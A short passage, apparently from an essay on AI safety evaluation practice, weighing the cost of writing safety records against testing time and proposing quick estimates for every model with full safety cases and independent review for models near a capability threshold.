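Writing also takes time away from testing. If four people each spend two days on a record, the team loses eight working days it could have spent testing what the model does when given more time. A private estimate and a prediction about what testers will find each take only a few minutes, so a developer could require these for every model and save full safety cases and outside review for models that might be near a threshold. Someone outside the team should decide which models need the extra work, so that the team can't avoid it by calling a borderline model an easy case.
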